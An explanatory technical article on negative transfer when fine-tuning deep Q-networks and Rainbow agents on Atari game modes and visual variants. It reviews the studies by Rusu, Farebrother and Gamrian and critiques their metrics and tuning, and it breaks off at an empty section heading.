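# Negative transfer when fine-tuning deep Q-networks on Atari game modes and variants

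## Deep Q-networks, Atari game modes and how transfer is measured

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that plays a video game by predicting how much reward will follow each available move and taking the move with the highest prediction. DeepMind researchers presented the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and a 2015 version became the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of the games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Training is slow and usually takes 200 million frames per game, which is about 38 days of real-time play according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017).

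Reusing a trained network is therefore attractive. An agent (the network plus the rules by which it acts and learns) first trains on a *source task*. *Fine-tuning* then continues its training on a *target task*, starting from the weights it has learned. The baseline is an agent that learns the target task *from scratch*, starting with random weights. If the source training does harm, so that the fine-tuned agent learns more slowly than the baseline or ends with a lower score, the result is called *negative transfer*.

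Many Atari cartridges carry several versions of the same game, which makes them well suited to studying transfer. Some experiments on these versions, and on versions that researchers made themselves, have produced large gains, while others have produced negative transfer between tasks that a human player would find nearly identical.

### Rewards, returns and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical *reward*. At each step, the agent takes an *action* in the game's current *state*, then receives a reward and a new state. Two functions define the task. The transition function p(s′ | s, a), usually called the *dynamics*, gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that transition, which on Atari is the change in the game's score.

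The agent's aim is to maximise the *discounted return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. DQN uses 0.99, so delaying a point by 100 steps cuts its worth to about 0.37. (Published scores are plain undiscounted sums. Agents train on the discounted version anyway because, as Machado and colleagues note, they generally score better that way.)

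A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, estimates the Q-values of the best policy by trial and error. After each step it applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a small step size. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the move earns 1 point, and the best Q-value in the next state is 6. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, the error is 1.94, and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate from 5 to 5.194. Because the target includes an estimated Q-value, an error in one state's estimate can spread to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

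Every Q-value therefore combines reward and dynamics in a single number. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* that, under the same policy, Q-values generally differ between two tasks if either the rewards or the dynamics differ, and that a change confined to a few states can alter Q-values everywhere. In Freeway, for example, a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic and earns a point at the far side. If only the cars in the top lane speed up, a step forward from the bottom kerb works exactly as before, but its Q-value falls because it includes the discounted point at the top, which now comes later or less often.

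The agent chooses actions by ranking their Q-values, so it can choose the right action on a new task even when all the Q-values are wrong. But fine-tuning will still push them towards the values for the new task, which can disturb anything useful the network had learned.

### From Q-learning to DQN

An Atari 2600 has 1,024 bits of memory and so potentially 2¹⁰²⁴ states, too many for a table of Q-values. DQN uses a neural network instead. Its input is the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels (a single image would not show which way a ball is moving). Three convolutional layers, which scan the images for local patterns, and one fully connected layer turn this input into a list of numbers, the *representation*. A final layer, the *value head*, turns the representation into one Q-value per action. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the squared difference between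 the network's Q-value and the Q-learning target.

Done naively, this tends to be unstable. DQN adds two devices for stability, plus a rule for exploration:

- **Replay buffer.** The agent stores its recent experience, typically the last million frames, and trains on small random samples from it. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and random sampling breaks up that correlation.
- **Target network.** A second copy of the network, which the algorithm updates less often, supplies the estimate inside the target. Otherwise each update would also move the thing it was aiming at.
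- **Epsilon-greedy choice.** With a small probability ε the agent takes a random action; the rest of the time it takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the DQN runs of Machado and colleagues, ε started at 1 and fell to 0.01 over the first million frames.

A pretrained network transfers its action values as well as its representation. Under epsilon-greedy action selection, those values influence which actions the agent takes, and so which experience enters the replay buffer. This should help when rewards are rare and the behaviour learned on the source task leads towards them, and hurt when it leads away from them.

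DQN also *clips* rewards, keeping only their sign, so every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1. This lets the same settings work across games with very different scoring scales. It also means that doubling the points for each alien in Space Invaders would not change the task for DQN.

Later members of the DQN family keep this basic design. The largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so taking the maximum biases DQN's value estimates upward. Double DQN reduces this bias by choosing the next action with the network in training and reading that action's value from the target network. Rainbow combines Double DQN with several other improvements. One is prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large prediction errors more often than others. In the tests for *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), DQN with this change beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games. Another is multi-step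 learning, which adds up several real rewards before using an estimate for the rest. Rainbow also predicts a distribution of possible returns for each action, though it still acts on the average. QR-DQN describes that distribution by its quantiles. The name "Rainbow" is used somewhat loosely. Rusu and colleagues, for example, used a version that had a newer way of modelling the distribution and left out two of the original components.

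### The Arcade Learning Environment and its switches

Nearly all of this work uses the software introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which gives agents a common interface to Atari 2600 games. The paper reported results on more than 55 of them. The agent receives the screen and the score, and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. Commercial designers made the games for human players decades ago, so researchers could not have tailored them to an algorithm.

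The original environment had a weakness that bears directly on transfer. It was deterministic: the same button presses always produced the same game. Machado and colleagues showed how much an agent could exploit this with a deliberately crude algorithm, the Brute, which searches for one good sequence of presses and largely ignores what is on the screen. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN. They then introduced *sticky actions*, under which the console repeats the previous action with probability 25% at each time step. The Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. A memorised sequence would be worthless in almost any altered version of a game, so without sticky actions a failure to transfer might reflect nothing more interesting than that. (Sticky actions do not stop a network from fitting its training game too closely in subtler ways.)

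The same new version of the environment, whose journal paper appeared in 2018, let agents use two console switches, one for the game *mode* and one for the *difficulty*. Each combination is a *variant*, or "flavour" in some papers, and mode 1 at difficulty 0 is often written m1d0. The default is usually m0d0. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, count 48 games with more than one variant, for a total of 414 variants. The number varies widely by game. Asteroids has 66 variants, Space Invaders has 32 and Kangaroo has two.

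Earlier work had shown that negative transfer can arise between dissimilar tasks. Machado and colleagues thought it "less likely" between variants of the same game, because the variants' states are closely related, but they did not test this.

### Three kinds of change

Two versions of a game can differ in their visuals, dynamics or reward. The cleanest examples come from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which provides 50 variations on 16 Atari games, most of them made by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs.

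- **Observation.** In Freeway, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to zero paints every car black. The traffic moves as before and the points are the same.
- **Dynamics.** Other cells in Freeway govern the cars' movement. Setting them to a single value makes all the cars drive at one speed, in a line. The cars look the same and a crossing still earns a point.
- **Reward.** In Kangaroo the player climbs towards a joey and can punch monkeys on the way. Cutting the reward for punches and raising the reward for reaching the joey changes what the agent should do, while the game itself runs as before.

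DQN clips rewards, so in the Kangaroo example a punch worth fewer points still gives a reward of +1. The cut would change the agent's reward only if it lowered a punch's value to zero or below.

The console's own switches usually change observations and dynamics together. Mode 1 of Freeway adds buses, puts more vehicles in some lanes and speeds all of them up. The difficulty switch in Space Invaders widens the player's cannon, which changes the picture and also makes the cannon easier to hit. A few switches come close to changing only one of the two. Freeway's difficulty switch changes the dynamics by deciding whether a collision knocks the chicken back one lane or all the way to the kerb. One Breakout mode changes the observations by hiding the bricks. This is harsher than changing colours, because a player can still see black cars but has to remember where invisible bricks are, and a network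 with four frames of input has very little memory.

The switches hardly ever change the reward. Farebrother and colleagues state that every mode of Freeway rewards the same thing, reaching the top of the screen. The closest to an exception is Breakout, where Rusu and colleagues describe one of the design factors as the rules for how points accumulate. Even there, the "Breakthru" rules work largely through the dynamics (the ball continues through the bricks instead of bouncing off them), and "Timed Breakout" keeps ordinary Breakout's transitions and shows a clock in place of the score. Slow learning after a switch is changed is therefore weak evidence about reward in particular, because the change in dynamics would change the Q-values anyway.

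### Measuring transfer

The *zero-shot score* is the source agent's score on the target task before any training on that task. A low score does not by itself show negative transfer, because the agent's learned representation may still be a good starting point for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also go badly after a decent zero-shot score.

The *score after a fixed budget* compares the fine-tuned agent with an agent trained from scratch, after both have had the same amount of training on the target task. Rusu and colleagues also express such scores as a percentage of what an agent trained from scratch reaches with 20 times the data, so that results can be compared across games. The percentage can exceed 100 because that agent's score is not an upper limit.

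Measured transfer depends heavily on the chosen training budget, since one agent may lead early and the other late, and the score of the baseline trained from scratch can also change. In the benchmark of Machado and colleagues, DQN on default Breakout averaged 75.1 points at 50 million frames and only 35.1 at 200 million, with a standard deviation of 22.6 across five runs at the later point. A fine-tuned agent that scored 50 would appear to fail against the 50-million-frame baseline and succeed against the 200-million-frame one.

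Counting total frames includes those spent on source training. Farebrother and colleagues trained on the default variant for 50 million frames and fine-tuned for another 50 million, and they report agents trained from scratch for both 50 and 100 million frames. The 50-million comparison tests whether the pretrained weights are a better starting point than random ones, while the 100-million comparison tests whether source training was a better use of frames than training longer on the target game. Source training adds fewer frames per target when one source agent is fine-tuned on several variants. Two variants would take 150 million frames in all, against 200 million for two 100-million-frame runs from scratch.

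Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action for four or five frames (the frame skip), so 50 million frames amount to 12.5 million decisions at a skip of four and 10 million at a skip of five. Machado and colleagues recommend counting every frame, including skipped ones, but not every paper is explicit about its unit. Rusu and colleagues give their budgets in "environment steps". They most likely mean frames, since they call their 200 million the standard limit. If they meant decisions at a skip of four, the figure would be 800 million frames.

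A learning curve plots score against training time, and the *area ratio* compresses two such curves into one number. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, define it as:

r = (area under the pretrained agent's curve − area under the scratch curve) / area under the scratch curve

If the areas are 80 for the pretrained agent and 100 for the scratch agent, r = (80 − 100) / 100 = −0.2, so the pretrained agent accumulated 20% less and transfer was negative. This works well as long as scores stay above zero, but in some games they don't. In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so a beginner scores close to −21. If the areas are −20 for the pretrained agent and −10 for the scratch agent, r = (−20 + 10) / −10 = +1, which looks like excellent positive transfer even though the pretrained agent did worse.

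| Pretrained area | Scratch area | r | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | −0.2 | scratch |
| −20 | −10 | +1 | scratch |
| −10 | −20 | −0.5 | pretrained |
| −10 | 10 | −2 | scratch |
| 10 | −10 | −2 | pretrained |

The last two rows are hard to interpret. When both areas are positive, r cannot fall below −1, the value for a pretrained agent that never scores. A lower value means that one area is positive and the other negative, but we can't tell which from r alone. In Sabatelli and Geurts's Pong results, r falls to about −3, so this problem occurs in practice. Adding 21 to every Pong score before computing the areas would fix the sign problem, but the size of r would then depend on the amount added.

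Even when scores are positive, the area under the learning curve does not capture the curve's shape. Machado and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish steady progress from unstable learning, and that an agent whose performance peaks early and then collapses can still rank higher.

### Skill and reward

A person who has learned to dodge traffic in Freeway would need no new practice at dodging if told that the point is now scored in the sixth lane. The skill (seeing the cars, judging their speed, timing a step) is separate from the knowledge of what earns points. Whether a DQN has a similar separation is an open question. The representation might encode the skill and the value head the reward, so that a new reward would require little more than a new head. But training shapes both parts together, using targets that already combine reward and dynamics, and nothing in the algorithm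 requires the network to separate them.

The experiments on console variants, repainted screens, other games and altered rewards all address whether the network's skill is separable from the reward it was trained on. If it were, most of the skill should remain usable when the reward changes, and a fine-tuned agent should comfortably beat one that starts from random weights.

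## Rainbow on 72 variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway

Farebrother and colleagues found in 2018 that a DQN trained without *regularization* (methods that discourage a network from fitting its training task too closely) was sometimes a worse starting point than random weights. Rusu and colleagues later ran a much larger test with Rainbow, a newer agent in the DQN family, and mostly got the opposite result. For each of three games, they took an agent trained on the default version and fine-tuned it on every other variant, 69 in all. On only two variants, the fine-tuned agent finished behind an agent trained from scratch for the same length of time.

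### Factors, experts and budgets

The three games are the best sellers among the four that Farebrother and colleagues used (the fourth is Hero). Rusu and colleagues treat each variant as a combination of separate design changes, or *factors*:

- **Space Invaders** has five on/off factors, which make 2⁵ = 32 variants. The player's cannon can be wider, the shields can move, the aliens' bombs can zigzag or fall faster, and the aliens can be invisible except for a moment after the player hits one.
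- **Breakout** has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 variants. There are two paddle widths and three sets of rules. The last factor offers a plain ball, a ball the player can steer in flight, a ball the player can catch and release, or an invisible wall.
- **Freeway** has 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 variants. There are two collision rules (back one lane or back to the kerb), four traffic densities, and either constant or random vehicle speeds.

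Their labels put the difficulty first, so 0_01 is the variant that other papers write as m1d0.

They trained an expert from scratch on each of the 72 variants for 200 million environment steps, without dropout (which switches off randomly chosen units during training) or an L2 penalty (which discourages large weights). They used Rainbow-IQN, a version of Rainbow that models the distribution of returns with an implicit quantile network (IQN), a close relative of QR-DQN. They then trained the default expert for another 10 million steps on each variant and, for comparison, trained a network with random weights for the same 10 million. Each score is averaged over the last 2 million steps of training and is also given as a percentage of the score of that variant's own expert.

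These steps are almost certainly frames, because the settings list an action repeat of four environment steps. The agent would therefore make only 2.5 million decisions in 10 million steps.

The initial training data probably matter too. Before any learning, the agent fills its replay buffer with 500,000 transitions. Its actions are random at first, but ε soon falls to 0.01, after which the network picks nearly all of them. The first training data therefore come largely from the source agent in a fine-tuning run and from an untrained network in a scratch run.

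### Scores on the 69 variants

The table gives medians over the scores that Rusu and colleagues list for each variant, leaving out the default game. Percentages are relative to the variant's expert.

| Game | Variants | Zero-shot | Scratch, 10M | Fine-tuned, 10M | Fine-tuned below scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 31 | 9% | 16% | 64% | 0 |
| Breakout | 23 | 58% | 38% | 100% | 1 |
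| Freeway | 15 | 3% | 27% | 57% | 1 |

Zero-shot scores are a poor predictor of performance after fine-tuning. On 44 of the 69 variants, the default agent scored lower before fine-tuning than the scratch agent did after its 10 million steps. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the scratch agent on 42 of those 44.

In Space Invaders, for example, the default agent averages 2,168 points on its own game but only 106 with the wider cannon. After 10 million steps of fine-tuning it reaches 1,499, while an agent trained from scratch reaches 315 and the expert 1,939. So the default agent's training still helped, even though its score initially fell by 95%. The benefit could come from its learned representation, or from even a badly adapted Space Invaders player collecting better training data than an untrained network. Rusu and colleagues transferred all the weights at once, so their experiment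 can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Freeway scores, in crossings per game, vary more:

| Variant | Change from default | Expert | Zero-shot | Scratch, 10M | Fine-tuned, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0_01 | thick traffic | 25.83 | 0.37 | 5.94 | 23.55 |
| 0_02 | thicker traffic | 27.13 | 0.10 | 4.98 | 11.14 |
| 0_04 | random speeds | 33.30 | 18.30 | 21.86 | 24.55 |
| 0_05 | thick traffic, random speeds | 25.65 | 1.74 | 7.96 | 9.94 |
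| 1_02 | thicker traffic, knocked back to the kerb | 27.34 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |

On Freeway variant 0_01, the source agent can hardly cross the road before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scores four times as much as an agent trained from scratch. On 0_05, fine-tuning gains only two crossings. Five of the Freeway variants gain about three crossings or fewer, and all five have random speeds. They count as positive transfer, but each score comes from so few runs that some of these gains could be noise.

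Variant 1_02 is one of the two cases of negative transfer. The source agent never completes a crossing, so its replay buffer contains almost no reward to learn from, and 10 million steps later it still scores zero. The scratch agent does little better, with less than one crossing per game. The variant is learnable with enough time, since the expert scores 27.34.

A different source agent would have avoided the problem. Rusu and colleagues also tested experts on each other's variants without further training, and the expert from 0_02, which has the same traffic and the milder collision rule, scored 27.00 on 1_02. In Space Invaders, the expert for the wider cannon with zigzagging bombs scored 1,122 on the wider cannon alone, more than ten times the default agent's 106. The default game was often not the best source. In all three games, choosing randomly among the three best experts for a variant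 gave higher zero-shot scores than using the default expert, with a median above 40% of the variant expert's score. Identifying those three requires training the experts and playing test games on the target.

(There is an oddity in the Freeway tables. The zero-shot scores listed for the default expert match, to within 0.02, the scores listed elsewhere for the expert from 1_00, the default traffic with the harsher collision rule. The default expert's own column there is almost empty. The source agent may therefore have been the 1_00 expert. The two experts do equally well on their own variants, at about 33 crossings each, but 1_02 would then differ from the source task only in its traffic.)

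Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile also depends on how many variants someone wants to learn. For a single variant, training an expert from scratch for 200 million frames usually gave a better agent. The fine-tuned agent beat the expert on 15 of the 69 variants, and eight of those were Timed Breakout variants, whose scores are suspect for reasons given below. For all 31 Space Invaders variants, training one source agent and fine-tuning it takes 510 million frames, while training a separate expert for each takes 6.2 billion.

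### What happens when changes combine

Rusu and colleagues use analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test which factors affect scores. ANOVA calculates a ratio, F, by dividing how much average scores differ between variants by how much scores differ among agents trained on the same variant. A large F means that the differences between variants are too big to attribute to chance in individual runs.

A factor's *main effect* is the change in score when that factor changes, averaged over all settings of the other factors. If factors acted independently, adding up their main effects would predict the score on any variant. An *interaction* is a departure from that prediction, and it means the effect of one change depends on which others are present.

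The Freeway experts, for example, make 33.10 crossings on the default game, 33.30 with random speeds and 32.97 in the thickest traffic. Adding the two effects predicts about 33.2 crossings when both changes are present, but the experts make 28.74. The same thing happens with the harsher collision rule, where the scores are, in the same order, 33.08, 33.39, 32.88 and 28.81.

The fine-tuned agents show a similar pattern in some cases. With the milder collision rule, the fine-tuned agent makes about 10 fewer crossings in thick traffic, about 9 fewer with random speeds and 23.5 fewer with both, compared with an agent that kept training on the default game.

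Statistically significant interactions between changes appeared in all three games, for both the experts and the zero-shot scores. Rusu and colleagues conclude that these interactions, as well as the changes themselves, explain why transfer has limited success on variants with several modifications. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a significant interaction shows only that the effects aren't additive, not whether the combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

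For zero-shot scores in Space Invaders, by contrast, two changes together often reduce the score by less than the sum of their separate reductions. Moving shields reduce the default agent's score from 2,168 to 427, and zigzagging bombs reduce it to 1,243. Adding those losses would put the score on the combined variant at about −500, which is impossible. The actual score is 413, barely lower than with moving shields alone, because the shields already eliminate most of the score that the bombs could reduce.

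The five main effects account for roughly 80% of the variation between variants in the Space Invaders experts' mean scores, but only about 43% in the mean zero-shot scores. Interactions therefore seem to matter much more for transfer than for learning from scratch, though part of the difference arises because scores cannot fall below zero.

The factors that make a variant hard to learn are not always the ones that make it hard to transfer to. Freeway's collision rule had no significant effect on the experts but did affect zero-shot scores. In Space Invaders, zigzagging bombs had a significant effect on the experts but not on zero-shot scores. The biggest influences on zero-shot transfer were the wider cannon in Space Invaders, the traffic in Freeway and the scoring rules in Breakout.

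### Breakthru and Timed Breakout

The Breakout rules come nearest to changing the reward. In the ordinary game, according to the manual on Atari's website, bricks are worth 7, 4 or 1 points depending on colour, and clearing two walls earns the maximum of 864. After reward clipping, every brick is worth +1 to the agent.

In Breakthru, where the ball carries on through the wall, one good return can earn many bricks in quick succession. In Timed Breakout, which according to Rusu and colleagues keeps the ordinary dynamics and changes the display, the player tries to clear the wall as quickly as possible. The table shows a selection of variants with the full-width paddle:

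| Variant | Expert | Zero-shot | Scratch, 10M | Fine-tuned, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (default) | 264.6 | 264.6 | 6.7 | 342.2 |
| Breakout, invisible wall | 247.0 | 22.0 | 6.1 | 70.0 |
| Breakthru | 386.3 | 316.5 | 202.9 | 385.4 |
| Breakthru, invisible wall | 385.6 | 197.6 | 203.6 | 356.1 |
| Timed | 71.9 | 116.9 | 82.4 | 112.0 |
| Timed, catch | 255.4 | 253.5 | 72.8 | 320.4 |
| Timed, invisible wall | 82.4 | 50.2 | 75.7 | 90.1 |

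Breakthru is a fairly clear success for transfer. The default agent's Q-values must be wrong at first, since a returned ball earns more than in ordinary Breakout. But moving the paddle under the ball is still right, and even without further training the agent scores more on Breakthru than on ordinary Breakout. After fine-tuning, it matches an expert trained with 20 times as much data on Breakthru. Hiding the wall reduces the default agent's score by about 38% in Breakthru, compared with more than 90% in ordinary Breakout, perhaps because aiming matters less when the ball passes straight through the bricks.

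Ordinary Breakout with invisible bricks shows that a variant can be hard to transfer to without being hard to learn. The expert scores nearly as much with invisible bricks as with visible ones (247.0 against 264.6), but the default agent's score drops to 22.0 and recovers only to 70.0 after fine-tuning.

On four of the eight Timed Breakout variants, the default agent beats the timed expert without further training. On five of the eight, an agent trained from scratch for 10 million steps also outscores the expert trained for 200 million. Rusu and colleagues call the experts' low scores on Timed Breakout the most surprising of their results from training on single variants.

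These scores probably don't count bricks. An agent trained from scratch scores 82.4 on the timed game after 10 million steps, compared with 6.7 on the ordinary game. If only the display had changed, it should learn both games about equally quickly. The default agent's scores are also hard to explain by a change of display alone. Switching to the timed rules reduces its score from 264.6 to 116.9 when the wall is visible, but raises it from 22.0 to 50.2 when the wall is invisible. Unfamiliar digits at the top of the screen might confuse the agent, but they are unlikely to more than double the number of invisible bricks it hits.

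A simpler explanation is that the recorded "score" in these modes is the clock, or something that grows with it. A score of 116.9 would then mean roughly two minutes of play. The catch variants fit this explanation well, because holding the ball on the paddle uses up time and these variants have the highest timed scores, with fine-tuning reaching 434.0 on the one with the narrow paddle. Rusu and colleagues also mention that some variants have different scoring scales. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and settling it would require checking how the environment computes the reward in those modes.

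If the inference is right, Timed Breakout is an exception to the rule that the switches do not change the reward. The agent would receive a point for each second of play, whichever bricks it hit. A steady reward that barely depends on the agent's actions gives it little guidance about where to put the paddle, which would explain the weak experts. The default agent learned to keep the ball in play to hit bricks, which also prolongs the game. Its skill would then have transferred despite the change of reward, but only because the same behaviour happened to earn the new reward too.

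The second case of negative transfer is in this group. With timed rules, an invisible wall and the narrow paddle, the fine-tuned agent scores 67.7 and the scratch agent 74.8. The expert scores only 63.2. Since 190 million extra frames of training made the agent worse on this variant, it would be unwise to conclude much from it.

### How tuning could hide negative transfer

For every variant, Rusu and colleagues searched a grid of training settings and averaged the scores of the three best agents. The expert grid has 32 combinations with two random seeds each, for a total of 64 runs, and the fine-tuning grid has 18 combinations, for a total of 36 runs. They chose this approach because a badly chosen setting could make a variant look harder than it is, and they acknowledge that selecting the best runs biases the scores upward.

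Selecting the three best runs from the same grid also makes the ANOVA look more decisive than it should. These runs will usually be closer together than three ordinary runs, and a smaller spread within each variant gives a larger F.

The comparison between fine-tuning and training from scratch is less vulnerable, provided both get the same selection. But the fine-tuning grid includes learning rates as low as 10⁻⁷, at which the network may barely change. If ordinary learning rates would badly damage a good source agent, the search can pick a tiny one and leave the agent almost unchanged, which could hide negative transfer that a fixed learning rate would expose. This can only happen where the source agent already beats the scratch agent, as it did on 25 of the 69 variants. It can't explain the 42 variants on which fine-tuning started behind and finished ahead.

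A weak baseline is a more serious possibility. The learning rates tried for experts go up to 10⁻³, while those for fine-tuning stop at 10⁻⁴. Rusu and colleagues describe the scratch run as the fine-tuning procedure with random initial weights, which suggests that it used the fine-tuning grid. If so, the highest learning rate was not tried on the runs that had the least time to learn from random weights. This could exaggerate positive transfer everywhere, though it seems unlikely to explain gaps as large as 1,499 against 315.

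The percentages also need some caution. When the default Space Invaders expert trained for another 10 million steps on its own game with the fine-tuning settings, its score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. The original 200 million steps had evidently left it far below what the algorithm could reach. On 0_01, which adds moving shields, fine-tuning reached 8,950 points, or 540% of the expert's score. Some of that gain may come from the new settings and extra training and have little to do with the change of task.

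Six of the 32 Space Invaders experts also have suspiciously round scores, such as 2,250.00 and 600.00. They are the same six whose results on other variants are missing, so the scores may be estimates. This affects the percentages but not the comparison between fine-tuning and training from scratch, which uses only the raw scores.

### Why the result differs from the 2018 study

The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter:

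| | Farebrother and colleagues | Rusu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | DQN | Rainbow-IQN |
| Source training | 50 million frames | 200 million frames |
| Fine-tuning | 50 million frames | 10 million frames |
| Scratch baseline | 50 and 100 million frames | 10 million frames |
| Settings | not tuned for each variant | a grid search for each variant |
| Variants | a few from four games | all 72 from three games |

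Rusu and colleagues used every variant of their three games, including any that the 2018 study used, and fine-tuning beat training from scratch on nearly all of them. A lucky selection of variants within these games therefore can't explain the contrast between the two studies. Rusu and colleagues have no results for the fourth game in the 2018 study.

Longer source training is not enough to cause negative transfer either. Networks trained four times as long on the default game were usually good starting points here, even though the extra training might be expected to make them more specialised and harder to retrain. Every source agent trained for the full 200 million frames, so it is unknown whether a shorter source run would have been even better.

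Explicit regularization was not necessary for positive transfer, at least with Rainbow-IQN. However, Rusu and colleagues replaced the usual optimisers with plain gradient descent and capped the size of each gradient, partly to keep the network's weights from growing. They share the intuition that a network closer to its random starting point may be easier to adapt. An L2 penalty also keeps weights small, so their training may have had some of the same effect.

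The algorithm and the tuning changed together, so the data cannot separate their effects. Running the 2018 DQN through the same grid would help, as would running Rainbow-IQN with one fixed set of settings.

The training budget may matter just as much. Rusu and colleagues say that their 10 million steps follow the 2018 study, but the main fine-tuning runs in that study lasted 50 million frames. The mismatch may come from frame skip, since 50 million frames at five frames per decision are 10 million decisions. A short budget favours the agent with a head start. On default Breakout, the scratch agent had 6.7 points after 10 million steps, and the expert eventually reached 264.6. If pretraining speeds up early learning but limits the agent's later scores, a comparison at 10 million frames would show positive transfer and one at 50 million might show negative transfer. Fine-tuning both kinds of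 agent for 50 million frames and recording scores along the way would test this directly.

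## Visual changes that leave the game itself unchanged

The console's switches usually alter the picture and the dynamics together, so when fine-tuning on a new mode goes badly, it is hard to tell which change is responsible. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) changed only the picture, drawing extra shapes on the Breakout screen and leaving the ball, paddle, bricks and scoring alone. Starting from a trained network was still no better than starting from random weights, and was sometimes worse.

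The agent in this experiment used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), not DQN. An A3C network outputs a probability for each action and a single estimate of the return from the current state. The agent samples its actions from those probabilities and never computes Q-values. A3C also has no replay buffer, and it explores through the randomness of its policy instead of through epsilon-greedy choice. The experiment therefore shows that a purely visual change can make fine-tuning fail in a convolutional network trained on Atari rewards, but not that a DQN would be affected in the same way.

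### Breakout with extra shapes

There were four variants:

- **Constant rectangle.** A rectangle the size of a brick sits at a fixed place in the background.
- **Moving square.** A square jumps between three fixed places, changing every 1,000 steps.
- **Green lines.** Lines of different sizes cross the background. They hide part of the ball in some frames, so this variant also takes away a little information.
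- **Diagonals.** Diagonal lines fill the left side of the background.

A3C reached over 400 points on ordinary Breakout. On the variants, without further training, the same agent never scored more than 3.

It had nothing new to learn about how to play. If the change is purely visual, every picture t in the variant has a counterpart G(t) in the original game, and the correct Q-values are identical:

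Q\*(t, a) in the variant = Q\*(G(t), a) in the original

The same goes for the action probabilities and state values that A3C learns. So in principle, the agent only had to learn to interpret the new visuals.

Gamrian and Goldberg tried four ways of fine-tuning. In the table, "copied" layers start with the source agent's weights, and "frozen" layers keep those weights fixed throughout training.

| Setting | First three convolutional layers | Layers in between | Output layers |
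|---|---|---|---|
| Full | copied | copied | copied |
| Random output | copied | copied | random |
| Partial | copied, frozen | copied | copied |
| Partial random | copied, frozen | random | random |

Training lasted 60 million frames on the original game and another 60 million on the variant, and each learning curve is an average of three runs. In the best cases, fine-tuning took as long as training from scratch, and in others it was slower. The harm was most striking with the rectangle, where agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while fine-tuned agents struggled to pass 200 and varied a lot from run to run.

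The rectangle changes very few pixels, so the harm doesn't depend on how much of the screen is different. It may matter that the rectangle looks like a brick, but nobody has tested this.

Gamrian and Goldberg attribute the failure to the network overfitting to incidental details of its training images. That explains the 3 points before fine-tuning, but it is less clear why 60 million more frames of training did not restore performance.

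One possible explanation, specific to actor-critic methods, is that a trained actor assigns high probabilities to a few actions and so explores very little, even if those actions are wrong for the new images. But the random-output setting removes this preference by resetting the output layers, and it also did no better than training from scratch. Another possibility is that early updates, which come from very bad play, overwrite the later layers before the earlier ones have adapted to the new images. This would explain why the initial advantage disappears, but not why some fine-tuned agents end up worse than agents trained from scratch.

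The choice of settings may also have worked against transfer. Gamrian and Goldberg drew on work on image classifiers, where the early layers detect edges and textures that are useful for almost any image, so it makes sense to freeze them and retrain the rest. When a game changes only visually, the early layers are the ones that have to change, and the later ones could in principle stay as they are. None of the four settings freezes the later layers and retrains only the early ones.

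### Translating the picture back

In the paper's most informative test, Gamrian and Goldberg trained a second network to turn each frame of the variant into a frame of ordinary Breakout. The original agent then played the variant using the translated frames, without fine-tuning.

The translator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It was trained on unpaired screenshots from the two versions of the game, with the added requirement that translating an image to the other version and back should return the original. The screenshots came from an untrained agent, and 100,000 frames of the variant were enough.

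| Variant | Score without translation | Score with translation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

The source agent had scored 302 on ordinary Breakout, so translation restored essentially all of its performance. The network already had the skill, but the agent could not use it with the changed visuals. The result also confirms that the variants were the same game underneath, because a policy that never saw the extra shapes could play the variants as well as the original.

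These scores may be somewhat inflated, because each comes from a single test game and Gamrian and Goldberg picked the translator by its game score, which favours lucky results. With a different type of translator, CycleGAN, the agent scored between 253 and 360 on three of the variants but only 26 on the rectangle, most likely because the translation was bad. The main conclusion still holds. The translator was trained only on screenshots, without rewards or actions, so picking a good one could inflate a score but could hardly teach an agent to play Breakout.

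In the translated images, the ball sometimes disappeared and some bricks were smudged or missing. The agent coped with these errors but not with one extra rectangle, so it was more sensitive to some changes in the image than to others.

The experiment seriously complicates the claim that an agent's skill is tied to its reward. Fine-tuning failed even though every point came from the same event as before, so an unfamiliar picture can be enough to make learning slow. But the translation test leaves the reward unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the skill would survive a change of reward.

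The skill was present at the start of fine-tuning, but the later layers may have lost it along the way. Testing the agents on ordinary Breakout at intervals during fine-tuning would show whether and when this happened.

### Transfer without the old weights

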